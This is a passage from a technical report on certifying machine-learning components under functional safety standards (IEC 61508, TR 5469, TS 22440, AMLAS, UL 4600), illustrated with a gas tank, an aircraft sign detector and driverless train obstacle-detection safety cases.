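The introduction to TR 5469 comes close to Braband and Schäbe's argument. If a known scientific relationship connects the quantities that determine a function's behaviour, the input and output data are likely to be strongly correlated. According to the introduction, this leads to a "transparent and sufficiently complete model", which the developer can show to be compatible with functional safety requirements. But people often use AI where no such science exists, because the phenomena are too complex or too small, or because observing them would disturb them, and compatibility is then hard to show.

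The conclusion is reasonable, but the step that relies on correlation is weak. Anscombe's four data sets are equally correlated, but a straight line describes only one of them well. A network also doesn't become transparent just because its training data obey a law of nature.

Part of the trouble is that the word "model" is ambiguous. TR 5469 defines an AI model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data", which covers both the gas law and the trained network. Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper has the same ambiguity.

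The introduction also warns that if the training data leave out important cases, the derived model is wrong. As more observations come in, the common ones gain weight and the function may drift away from rare but real behaviour. A component that keeps learning in service also moves away from the behaviour that the developer tested.

### Three designs for the same tank

The three designs below illustrate the scheme. Each would close the inlet valve without human approval, so all three are at usage level A1.

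In the simplest design, a programmer uses the gas law to write a formula that predicts the rise in pressure from the temperature and the inflow. The recorded data are used only to estimate one constant, the volume that the gas can fill. A reviewer can read the program, trace it to its specification and work out the effect of a bad estimate. If the program predicts a rise of 2.5 bar before the valve has fully closed, but the estimated volume is 10 per cent too large, the true rise is 2.75 bar, and a margin of 0.25 bar covers the error. Although this component literally learns from data, its developer can follow IEC 61508 as it stands, so the component belongs in class I.

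The small network that reads temperature, inflow and level probably belongs in class II. It lacks a complete specification and traceable requirements, but other methods can make up for some of this. A solver may be able to prove that extra inflow never makes the network switch from "close" to "leave open", and 1,497 representative demands without a failure would support the claim that it meets its share of the failure budget. Disclosing the gas law would not by itself move the network to class I. A network that copies a complete table and has been checked against every entry has a stronger case for class I, since it has a full specification and an exhaustive test.

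Now suppose that a large network monitors the tank through a camera and closes the valve when it detects signs of danger. No theory describes those signs in terms of pixels, so all the assurance would have to come from data, the development process and the rest of the system. That might be enough at SIL 1, but at higher levels an assessor could easily conclude that the component is in class III.

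The developer of the camera system can also change the usage level instead of the class. If a conventional pressure trip meets SIL 2 on its own, the camera network only gives additional protection, and the plant remains acceptably safe if the network fails. TR 5469 places a network used this way at usage level C. This is probably the cheapest way to use a network that nobody can explain, provided the network cannot stop the trip from working.

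### What a class II component has to show

TR 5469 has a "three-stage realization principle" for components that cannot directly comply with existing standards. According to the catalogue summary, the stages are model creation, validation and execution. At each stage, the developer selects the properties that matter for the application, then derives acceptance criteria. Some properties come from existing standards such as IEC 61508, and others are specific to AI, including transparency, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and the ability to cope with a changing environment. Because developers select the properties case by case, two assessors could demand different properties of the same network.

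The methods in the report provide several kinds of evidence. Some clauses cover data preparation, the choice of metrics, testing in simulation and on real equipment, and designing a system with statistical evaluation. Others cover architecture, including redundant components and a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits. The report also applies process failure mode and effects analysis to training. In this analysis, engineers ask how each step of a process could go wrong and look for a way to prevent or detect the failure. In the tank example, someone might label an overpressure record "leave open", and a second person labeling the same records independently would probably catch the mistake.

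Whether AI failures are random or systematic is disputed, and TR 5469 leans towards systematic. It extends the catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI, and an annex covers how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to it. Ladkin calls statistical methods for evaluating safety-related software controversial. So a developer who offers an error rate but no evidence of how the network was made would be using only part of the scheme.

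Statistical evidence also depends on assumptions that may be untestable. A novelty detector, for example, should raise an alarm when a learned component receives an unfamiliar kind of input. Engineers can test the detector on novelties kept out of training, but the result is valid only if those novelties resemble the ones it will meet in use. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. For the tank, a detector that recognises two unfamiliar gas mixtures may still miss a third.

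Some of their remedies are organisational. They recommend that a separate team specify and collect the verification data, and suggest that several teams develop the requirements independently. Close agreement between the teams would be a sign that the requirements are valid, but a weaker one if all the teams had read the same accident reports, since they would then tend to overlook the same situations.

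### Does the split into model and algorithm fit a controller?

According to TR 5469, the capability of AI often comes from a model and an algorithm together. The model holds information, such as how to tell one kind of input from another, and the algorithm uses the model and the inputs to infer a result, such as a prediction. Ladkin compares this to an oracle and a program that queries it. TR 5469 states that "the algorithm itself does not play a functional safety role", although the algorithm has to be correct. Like a compiler or a software library, it can often be handled under the existing principles of IEC 61508.

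Ladkin tests this description on the NASA F-15 whose neural networks adapted its controls in flight. In his diagram, sensors measure the aircraft and its surroundings, and the software builds a representation of both. The adaptive controller turns that representation into commands for the actuators, and the sensors measure how the aircraft responds. Ladkin takes the representation of the aircraft and its surroundings to be the model, which leaves the controller as the algorithm.

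The controller fits the description badly. It does not query the model, because the designers decided in advance all the information it receives. Ladkin accepts that one could treat these as special cases, but he regards the output as an irreconcilable difference, since the controller produces commands rather than predictions. More seriously, the controller embodies all the system's information about its goals, contains the neural network, and can crash the aircraft with a wrong command. An assessor who treated it as a software library would overlook the most dangerous part of the system.

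Some of Ladkin's objections depend on how he separates the model from the algorithm. If the model is instead the network's parameters and the algorithm is the program that multiplies and adds them, the description works quite well for a frozen controller. Braband and Schäbe divide their 2022 safety case in much the same way. Ladkin's objection about predictions is also weak because, as he acknowledges, the passage he quotes gives a prediction only as an example. He says that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". He is right about "algorithm", but the published report does define "AI model". He may have worked partly from an earlier version, since he also refers to "the draft TR".

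His objection is much stronger for a controller that keeps learning, as the F-15's did. The program that changes the parameters during flight is an algorithm under any interpretation, and it certainly plays a functional safety role because it determines how the aircraft will behave a minute later. Even a frozen controller differs from an oracle in that its outputs affect its next inputs. Thousands of correct outputs for separate inputs therefore do not show that the loop is stable, and the National Academies warn that learned controllers can become unstable and cause crashes.

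Ladkin concludes that the standards still do not adequately cover the safety of adaptive controllers, even after the publication of TR 5469. He argues that any function that guards against wrong commands would have to sit between the controller and the actuators.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 takes over the idea of classes. National committees voted on the draft of Part 1 between February and May 2025. Its scope speaks of "software technology classes" and explains in a note that these relate to what people generally call artificial intelligence. The treatment depends on the class:

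- The standard applies to class I algorithms.
- It applies to class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- It gives no such route for class III algorithms.

A further note says that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL 3 processor running a class III network, but the SIL would describe only the processor. The draft also says that it gives no final SIL for only part of a safety function, so even a class I component would not have a SIL by itself.

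The software part, Part 3, is less clear. The British Standards Institution's page on the draft lists all three classes in one sentence without separating what applies from what does not. Its clause numbers for the definitions are also one lower than those in Part 1. These look like drafting errors, and the more careful wording in Part 1 is probably the better guide to what the committee meant.

For class I, the accepted evidence is conventional. The draft of Part 1 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but a developer may still claim that a function achieves its target failure measure if the work meets all the requirements. Braband and Schäbe's argument fits this approach poorly. Their model check could help to place a component in class I, but class I has no general provision for subtracting a software error rate from the failure budget. A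 developer who did so would still have to give the assessor the usual specification, reviews and tests.

The new rules on software tools may matter as much as the classes. The draft of Part 3 has a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools, which are programs that engineers use during development. A training program seems to be such a tool, since it produces the product's parameters. The draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which needs no other software tool, from indirect verification, which relies on other tools or on tests after integration. An engineer can directly verify a short generated program by reading it, but nobody can read the parameters of a large network that way, so its developer would have to rely on indirect verification and justify the solver or test program as well.

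IEC also says that Part 7 has a revised annex on proven in use, with new explanations and examples. It lists new requirements in Part 3 for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after changing the software. Such testing would be important for a retrained network, which may fail on inputs that its predecessor handled correctly. Part 3 also has an annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this phrase refers to standard software that engineers adapt to a particular plant by entering data, so the annex's title is not evidence that the committee has written rules for trained networks.

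The edition is close to completion. The project record for Part 2 shows that the final draft was registered on 29 May 2026 and that the next step is scheduled for 21 August. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, but its dates are not fully reliable, since it places the earlier committee vote in 2026 instead of 2025. Until the new edition appears, assessors have to work with the 2010 text, because the voting drafts carry a warning against using them for reference.

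### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The new IEC 61508 refers developers of class II components to TS 22440, which will therefore determine much of what they have to prove. TS 22440 is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but has a lower status than a full international standard. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The committees registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024. A vote and comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and Part 3 was still listed at that stage in late May.

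According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The safety specialists come from the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, so the series should at least be compatible with that standard. The series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, and covers how security threats can affect safety.

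According to its abstract, Part 1 gives requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, and keeps the three uses of AI from TR 5469. It extends one of them, the use of AI as a tool, to include verifying safety functions as well as designing and developing them. That would cover an AI program that searches for inputs on which the tank's network fails. Any failure it finds is good evidence, because an engineer can reproduce it. If it finds none, the assessor needs a reason to trust the program.

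The published descriptions list subjects but no acceptance criteria, so it is unclear from them how much a mathematical proof, a test record or an account of the training process will count. The subjects include architectures, so the working group could address Ladkin's objection. ISO/IEC describes Part 3 as examples of application, and a worked example of a learned controller would be especially useful there.

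If IEC 61508 is published before the requirements it refers to for class II components, developers of those components would probably have to agree on interim criteria with their assessor. TR 5469 would be the obvious starting point.

### Cars, aircraft and trains

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, was published in December 2024. It requires an assurance argument for the AI system, so a developer has to collect evidence and explain why it is sufficient. ISO's contents list for the draft includes a clause on applying ISO 26262, the older car standard, to the development of AI systems. The specification therefore supplements ISO 26262.

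European aviation has come closest to requiring numerical evidence. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Even counting errors on fresh samples cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates required in aviation, so a bound can support only part of the safety case.

The guidance planned for the railway standard EN 50716 leaves out safety-critical AI systems, but staff of the French railway safety authority have described what they would look for in one. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues require the developer to determine and demonstrate a level of accuracy "for a given area of use", which may specify the maximum speed, the light and the weather. The developer also has to guarantee that the train will not operate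 outside that area of use.

They think a formal proof of accuracy is unrealistic at present, so they assume that the safety demonstration will be partly statistical. But how much a classification error matters depends on how the train responds. In their example, a camera system classifies what lies ahead as nothing, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up to the permitted maximum in smoke because of the risk of fire. If the system mistakes one animal in ten for a tree, its accuracy is poor but the danger is no greater, since the train brakes either way. The system could have excellent overall accuracy and still mistake one person in a thousand for smoke, in which case the train would accelerate towards that person.

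This is why the authority would authorise only a whole vehicle or fixed installation, never the learned component on its own. Boucault and colleagues leave several questions open, including how many tests are enough and whether a developer has to prove that training reached the best possible parameters. Such a proof seems unnecessary for the failure budget, because a network with mediocre parameters is acceptable if its dangerous error rate is low enough. It would also be insufficient, since the rate could still be too high with the best possible parameters.

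They also require the operator to monitor accuracy over time, because a sensor can age, a tinted windscreen can change what the camera sees, and the railway may introduce a new type of signal. After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did, so they need the component in the same state as at the time of the accident and a recording of its inputs. Freezing the network before service makes it easy to preserve that state. The choice between recording the raw sensor data and recording only what the network received must be made in advance. Recording only the network's inputs could hide a fault in the processing that came before it.

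## How is a complete safety case put together?

A complete safety case connects every piece of evidence to a target for the whole system. For a learned component, the developer usually argues that the component meets limited requirements and that the rest of the system compensates for its remaining errors. Published methods give detailed guidance on the component, but two railway cases suggest that the argument about the rest of the system is at least as hard to make.

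### Claims, arguments and evidence

The evidence for a claim such as "the tank's network misses at most one demand in 500" might be a report of 1,497 demands without a miss. The argument is the set of reasons why the report supports the claim, for example that the plant runs the same network the engineers tested. If the plant runs a different network, the claim could be false even though the report is accurate.

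Many developers draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Boxes at the side give the context, the assumptions and the reasons for how a claim is divided. If the tank's operator later changes the gas mixture, the engineers can follow the lines from the assumption about the mixture to every claim that relies on it.

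Similar systems need similar safety arguments, so engineers also reuse arguments as patterns, with blanks for the details of each system. This saves work, but using a pattern for a system it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), provides such patterns for learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs from camera images. The developer fills in part of the safety case at each of the method's six stages.

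1. **Scope.** The developer describes the car, its surroundings and the component's role, and gives the component safety requirements that don't mention machine learning. In the example, it must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
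2. **Requirements.** The developer translates these into quantities that machine learning engineers measure. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed outlines. The network has to reach it in different levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with signs that are partly hidden or damaged.
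3. **Data.** The developer argues that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example uses images from Germany, so somebody has to remove signs that don't exist on British roads. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.
4. **Learning.** The developer records the reasons for choosing a type of network and a training method, trains many candidates, and tests them on data kept out of training. Several candidates may meet the requirements, and the developer then picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.
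5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen network on data that the developers have never used. They may also try to prove some of its properties.
6. **Deployment.** The developer shows that the network still meets its safety requirements as part of the car.

The stop sign example shows how easily a requirement can weaken in stage 2. A detector that found the sign in exactly 90 per cent of frames and never raised a false alarm would have an average precision of 0.90. It would satisfy the machine learning requirement but miss twice as many frames as the car's safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues tell the developer to show that the chosen score satisfies all three safety requirements, but this seems impossible for a score of 0.90.

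Stage 3 can also need more data than expected. The six conditions have three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations. Supporting a detection rate of 95 per cent in every combination, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 102,000 independent frames without a miss, though some combinations may never occur.

A model check fits most clearly in stages 1 and 2, where mechanics can show whether 80 metres is enough. A car that brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling at 79 kilometres per hour or less, even with no delay before braking. An assessor could therefore reject the 80-metre requirement for a faster road without looking at the network. Scientific theory also matters in stage 5 if the developer offers a proof, because the AMLAS pattern includes a claim that the formal model represents both the network and its environment.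 For the vancomycin network, the pharmacological equation would have to support that claim.

Test results enter the safety case in stages 4, 5 and 6 of AMLAS. A statistical bound belongs mainly in stage 5, but it can't be calculated directly from the verification data that AMLAS recommends. Paterson and colleagues want these data to over-represent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. A developer who wants a bound therefore also needs a separate random sample from the operational profile.

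A proof in stage 5 also has limited scope. In the example, a tool called DeepCert calculates how much simulated fog the network can tolerate before it misclassifies an image. The result holds only for the images in the verification set and for fog that behaves like the simulation, so the developer still has to argue that the images and the simulated fog resemble what the network will encounter on the road.

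Following all six stages doesn't establish that the case is complete. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, cite an earlier AMLAS case for a pedestrian emergency braking system. Its designers had severely restricted the operating conditions, yet the argument was huge, and Zeller and Schnitzer considered it still unclear whether the argument was complete and detailed enough.

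### What UL 4600 leaves open

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the subjects that the safety case for a whole product must cover and leaves the choice of method to the developer. AMLAS is a method for building the argument for one learned component, so a developer could use it for the part of a UL 4600 case that concerns that component.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses UL 4600 for a driverless freight train because the paper's argument does not fit the European railway standards. Under EN 50129, the railway standard for electronic signalling systems, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. Under UL 4600, the developer can also count errors left by imperfect training as failures. Gleirscher and colleagues would still use the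 railway standards for the parts of the train that don't learn, including the part that reacts to a detected obstacle.

This freedom means that two developers can cover the same checklist with arguments of very different strength. UL 4600 also sets no numerical targets for each SIL, so Gleirscher and colleagues had to take theirs from elsewhere. They write that the US Department of Transportation has approved the standard for certifying autonomous road vehicles, but their only reference is a video. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the reported approval is weak evidence that a regulator would accept a UL 4600 case.

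### From a system target to a limit for the network

A target such as "one missed sign in 5,000" applies to a system over a manoeuvre, but a network produces an answer for each image. For an aircraft system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs, Pai derives the requirement for each image from the system's target.

Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor consequences, such as a faulty warning from this system, at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The system's failure analysis limits missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

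The number of images depends on the aircraft's motion. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. It covers the remaining distance, about 19 metres, in 1.2 seconds, which is enough for twelve images at ten per second.

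As described earlier, the system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, then

probability of missing the sign = Σᵢ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result is very sensitive to p.

| Probability of missing one image | Probability of missing the sign |
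|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0039 |

The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to p = 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin. He then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that 26,393 test images would confirm the measured rate to within half that margin at 99.9 per cent confidence.

Successive images of one sign are not independent, so the developer would need about 26,000 separate approaches to a sign, with one image from each. But about 34,500 approaches without a missed sign would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, at the same confidence and without any assumption about how the twelve images are related. The limit for single images is useful for designing and comparing networks, but using it as evidence that the system meets its target saves little testing under Hoeffding's inequality and still requires assuming that the images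 are independent.

### A conventional monitor

A developer can avoid most of this work if a simple safety monitor can catch every dangerous decision. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* describes the usual design, in which the monitor checks the network's output, or what the valve or brake does, and switches to a safe value if it detects danger. The monitor has to meet the SIL that the hazard analysis originally gave the network, and the network then counts as not safety-related.

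This works only if the monitor is sufficiently independent of the network. Engineers have to look for causes that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, and for ways a failure of the network could spread to the monitor. A pressure trip with its own sensor, controller and valve would normally pass this analysis. A trip that ran on the network's processor could fail at the same time as the network.

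The network's error rate still matters because every dangerous decision is a demand on the monitor. If the tank's learned controller closed the outlet valve by mistake every month, the pressure trip would face more than one demand a year, so the hourly limits of IEC 61508 would apply to it.

The system also needs a safe action and enough time to take it. A tank's inlet can be closed, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. A monitor that acts only when the danger is obvious may act too late, while one that acts early will interrupt normal operation more often. If the interruptions are too frequent, staff will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

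The design fails most completely when the monitor has to do the same perception task as the network. Suppose a network checks the track ahead of a train and outputs "no obstacle". That output is correct if the track is clear, but it is the most dangerous one if a person is on the track. The monitor can't distinguish these cases from the output alone, so it has to detect independently whether a person is there. If a conventional program could do that reliably enough for the required SIL, the train wouldn't need the network.

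Partial checks are still possible. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, suggest comparing the network's results with maps, satellite positioning and measurements of the distance travelled. These comparisons could reveal when the network reports the wrong track or location. A program could also reject the detection of a pedestrian who appears to move 50 metres between two images. But none of these checks reveals a pedestrian whom the network never detected. A radar that stops the train for any solid object in its path would help more because it doesn't have to recognise a person, though it can also miss objects and raise false alarms.

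Thomas and Conrad think a single learned component, with good data and detailed tests, might reach the integrity that standards require of software without a SIL, or perhaps with a low SIL. They consider this too low for most safety-critical uses, so they also recommend combining several dissimilar channels.

### Six cameras on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate what such a combination could achieve. Their train travels at up to 120 kilometres per hour with nobody on board. The dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and they allow it at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3. They justify this level by pointing out that a collision endangers fewer people than if the train carried passengers.

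The basic module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A voter, a simple program that compares the two channels' outputs, reports an obstacle if either channel does. The complete system has three of these modules and a further voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. Barring faults in the voters or hardware, an obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

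To calculate the failure probability of one module, they describe it as a Markov chain, a set of states with rates for moving between them. The chain includes faults in the cameras, communication links and voter, but these hardly affect the result. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, the module misses about 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The hazard rate of the complete system is then

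(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times lower than the limit. A single module would not be enough. They give its rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, though their own inputs produce 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, and both are far above 10⁻⁷.

The 4 per cent is an assumption based on published results for image classifiers, which suggested that no channel would do better than 2 per cent. The paper also proposes a new test for classes of obstacle that a channel always misses. The test repeatedly draws images from a large database until every known class has appeared, and uses the number of draws to judge whether an unknown class could have escaped notice. The hazard rate calculation doesn't use this test, and the test needs a database that contains the overlooked obstacles.

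The design can also cause unnecessary braking, which the calculation leaves out. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised one false alarm in 100 hours, the train would brake for nothing about every 17 hours. The Markov chain contains only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, so it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

### What if the channels share a weakness?

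Multiplying the six miss probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. Separate cameras and power supplies are a good argument for independence in the hardware. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the image processing. An algorithm finds the pixels that most influenced each channel's output, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure.

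Passing this test is weak evidence of independent errors, because two channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both miss a person in dark clothes at night. The test compares the two channels within a module, but the calculation also requires independence between the three modules. The argument for that independence is that the modules use different training and image processing software.

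Some obstacles are simply harder to see than others, and this alone is enough to make errors coincide. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is so hard to see that each channel misses it half the time. Suppose also that, for any particular obstacle of this kind, the six channels really do fail independently. They will all miss it with probability 0.5⁶, or about 1 in 64, and the hazard rate from these obstacles is

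(2 / 24) × 0.001 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

That is 13 times the limit and almost 4,000 times the published result. These obstacles would add only 0.05 percentage points to a channel's average miss rate.

If a train meets two obstacles a day, the limit allows the whole system to miss about one in 830,000. Demonstrating this directly, at 95 per cent confidence, would take 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, or about 3,400 years of operation for one train. Any claim that the channels share so few errors therefore has to be based on an understanding of why they fail.

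Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect thick fog or a sandstorm, because its images would contain no recognisable shapes, and the train would then stop. Light fog that hid only distant obstacles might not trigger this check, because nearby objects would still be visible. They also suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Using different types of sensor is probably the best remedy for weaknesses that cameras share, since a dark coat that is hard to see on every camera may be easy to detect with radar.

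### A driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer, both at Siemens, build it around the top claim that the developer has dealt sufficiently with each of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels, overfitting and lack of robustness. The developer breaks each concern down into specific goals for the train and sets a verifiable requirement, if possible with a numerical threshold. Where nobody can calculate how a concern affects the train's safety, experts choose the threshold.

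Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods adequate for most of the list. Robustness tests address small disturbances in the images, reviews and documentation address poor design choices, and trials on a test track address problems with operational data. One concern, that the meaning of "obstacle" might change over time, they dismiss as irrelevant because people will not evolve during the life of a train. For four others, the project could not show that it had solved the problem:

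- **Synthetic data.** Methods exist for measuring how far artificial images differ from real ones, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of a harmful difference.
- **Rare and difficult situations.** The developer needs a way to find them within the train's operating conditions, and the train needs a reliable way to recognise situations that its training didn't cover.
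- **Uncertainty.** The project did not work on showing that the network's various uncertainties are small enough, or on monitoring them in service.
- **Changing data.** Methods for detecting a change in the inputs during operation exist, but the project had not applied them to this train.

These gaps also affect the numerical part of the argument. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn considers a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate. If the failure rate is estimated by counting misses, a test with 299 independent obstacles and no misses would support that target at 95 per cent confidence. Real trains rarely meet people or fallen trees, so the developer would probably have to create most of the 299 cases artificially. The test would then depend on synthetic images being realistic enough, which the project could not demonstrate.

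The target is far less strict than the freight train's. With two obstacles a day, missing 1 per cent of them gives a hazard rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 8,000 times Gleirscher and colleagues' limit. If the channels' errors were independent, a single two-channel module of their design would meet the 1 per cent target, so the choice of target can determine whether a train needs two channels or six.

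Specialists have not agreed on this choice. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis by Braband and colleagues that set levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3 for different driving functions. They also cite a study of railway accidents which found that human drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. If authorities and the public accepted human drivers as the benchmark, the target could become much easier to meet. But many trains can't stop within the distance a driver can see, so braking distance partly explains the low figure.

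The project produced an example safety case for the train and had it assessed. The case covered only certain functions and only questions specific to AI. Zeller and Schnitzer don't report that a railway authority accepted it. Four concerns were still open, so the case wouldn't have supported its top claim.

### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case with sound evidence can still be wrong if a link between two claims is weak. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines doubts about these links separately from the main argument. The developer adds a short argument for trusting each important link. The doubt may concern the context (whether the description of the surroundings is right), the evidence (whether it is valid and reliable) or the inference (whether the claim follows).

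To grade the doubts, Burton and Herd borrow four levels from Sheila Dow, an economist who studies uncertainty. For the freight train, they might look like this:

1. Chance makes the number of missed obstacles vary from one test to the next.
2. The measured miss rate has a confidence interval, which is wide if there were few tests.
3. The test images may not represent what the train will meet.
4. Nobody may know enough about why channels fail to say whether their errors are independent.

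More test images of the same kind reduce the doubt at level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. Knowledge at each level can range from certainty, through mild and severe uncertainty, to ignorance. Burton and Herd call an argument highly trustworthy only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, meaning that people know enough at each level to make a precise judgement. The freight train's calculation would fail this standard at level 4.

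They apply the scheme to a network that recognises pedestrians.

| Link | Doubt | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the inputs are well defined | Nobody can completely define a pedestrian | Detect every obstacle, human or not, and restrict the surroundings |
| Inference from measured properties to safety | The chosen properties may not include the flaw that causes an accident | Analyse the causes of errors found in testing |
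| Evidence that the system recognises unfamiliar inputs | Such inputs are rare and hard to define | Run dedicated tests, partly with synthetic data |

The first remedy is the most convincing because it changes the task instead of adding evidence. A car that brakes for anything solid in its path doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. The last remedy is much weaker, given safe.trAIn's experience with synthetic data.

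Other researchers have tried to express confidence in a whole argument as a single number, using Bayesian methods or theories of belief. Burton and Herd object that the result depends on subjective values for each link. Even so, a rough calculation can show how small the doubt has to be. If the freight train's six channels always failed together, the hazard rate would be 0.04 × 2 / 24, or about 0.0033 per hour. An assessor who gave this possibility a probability of 1 per cent would expect a hazard rate of at least 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 330 times the limit. The calculated rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would barely affect that figure. Total dependence is an extreme case, but the same problem arises whenever a very low failure rate rests on an assumption in which people have only moderate confidence.

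Burton and Herd don't say how much doubt an assessor should accept. They recommend restricting the system to simple surroundings at first and revising the safety case as experience accumulates. If observations from operation support the assumptions, the developer can argue for relaxing the restrictions. If observations contradict an assumption, the operator may have to limit the system's use or withdraw it until the developer has rebuilt the argument. If a train fails to detect a person on the track but the person steps off in time, the train will log nothing unusual, so the operator also needs an independent way to find missed obstacles, such as having people review a sample of the recordings.
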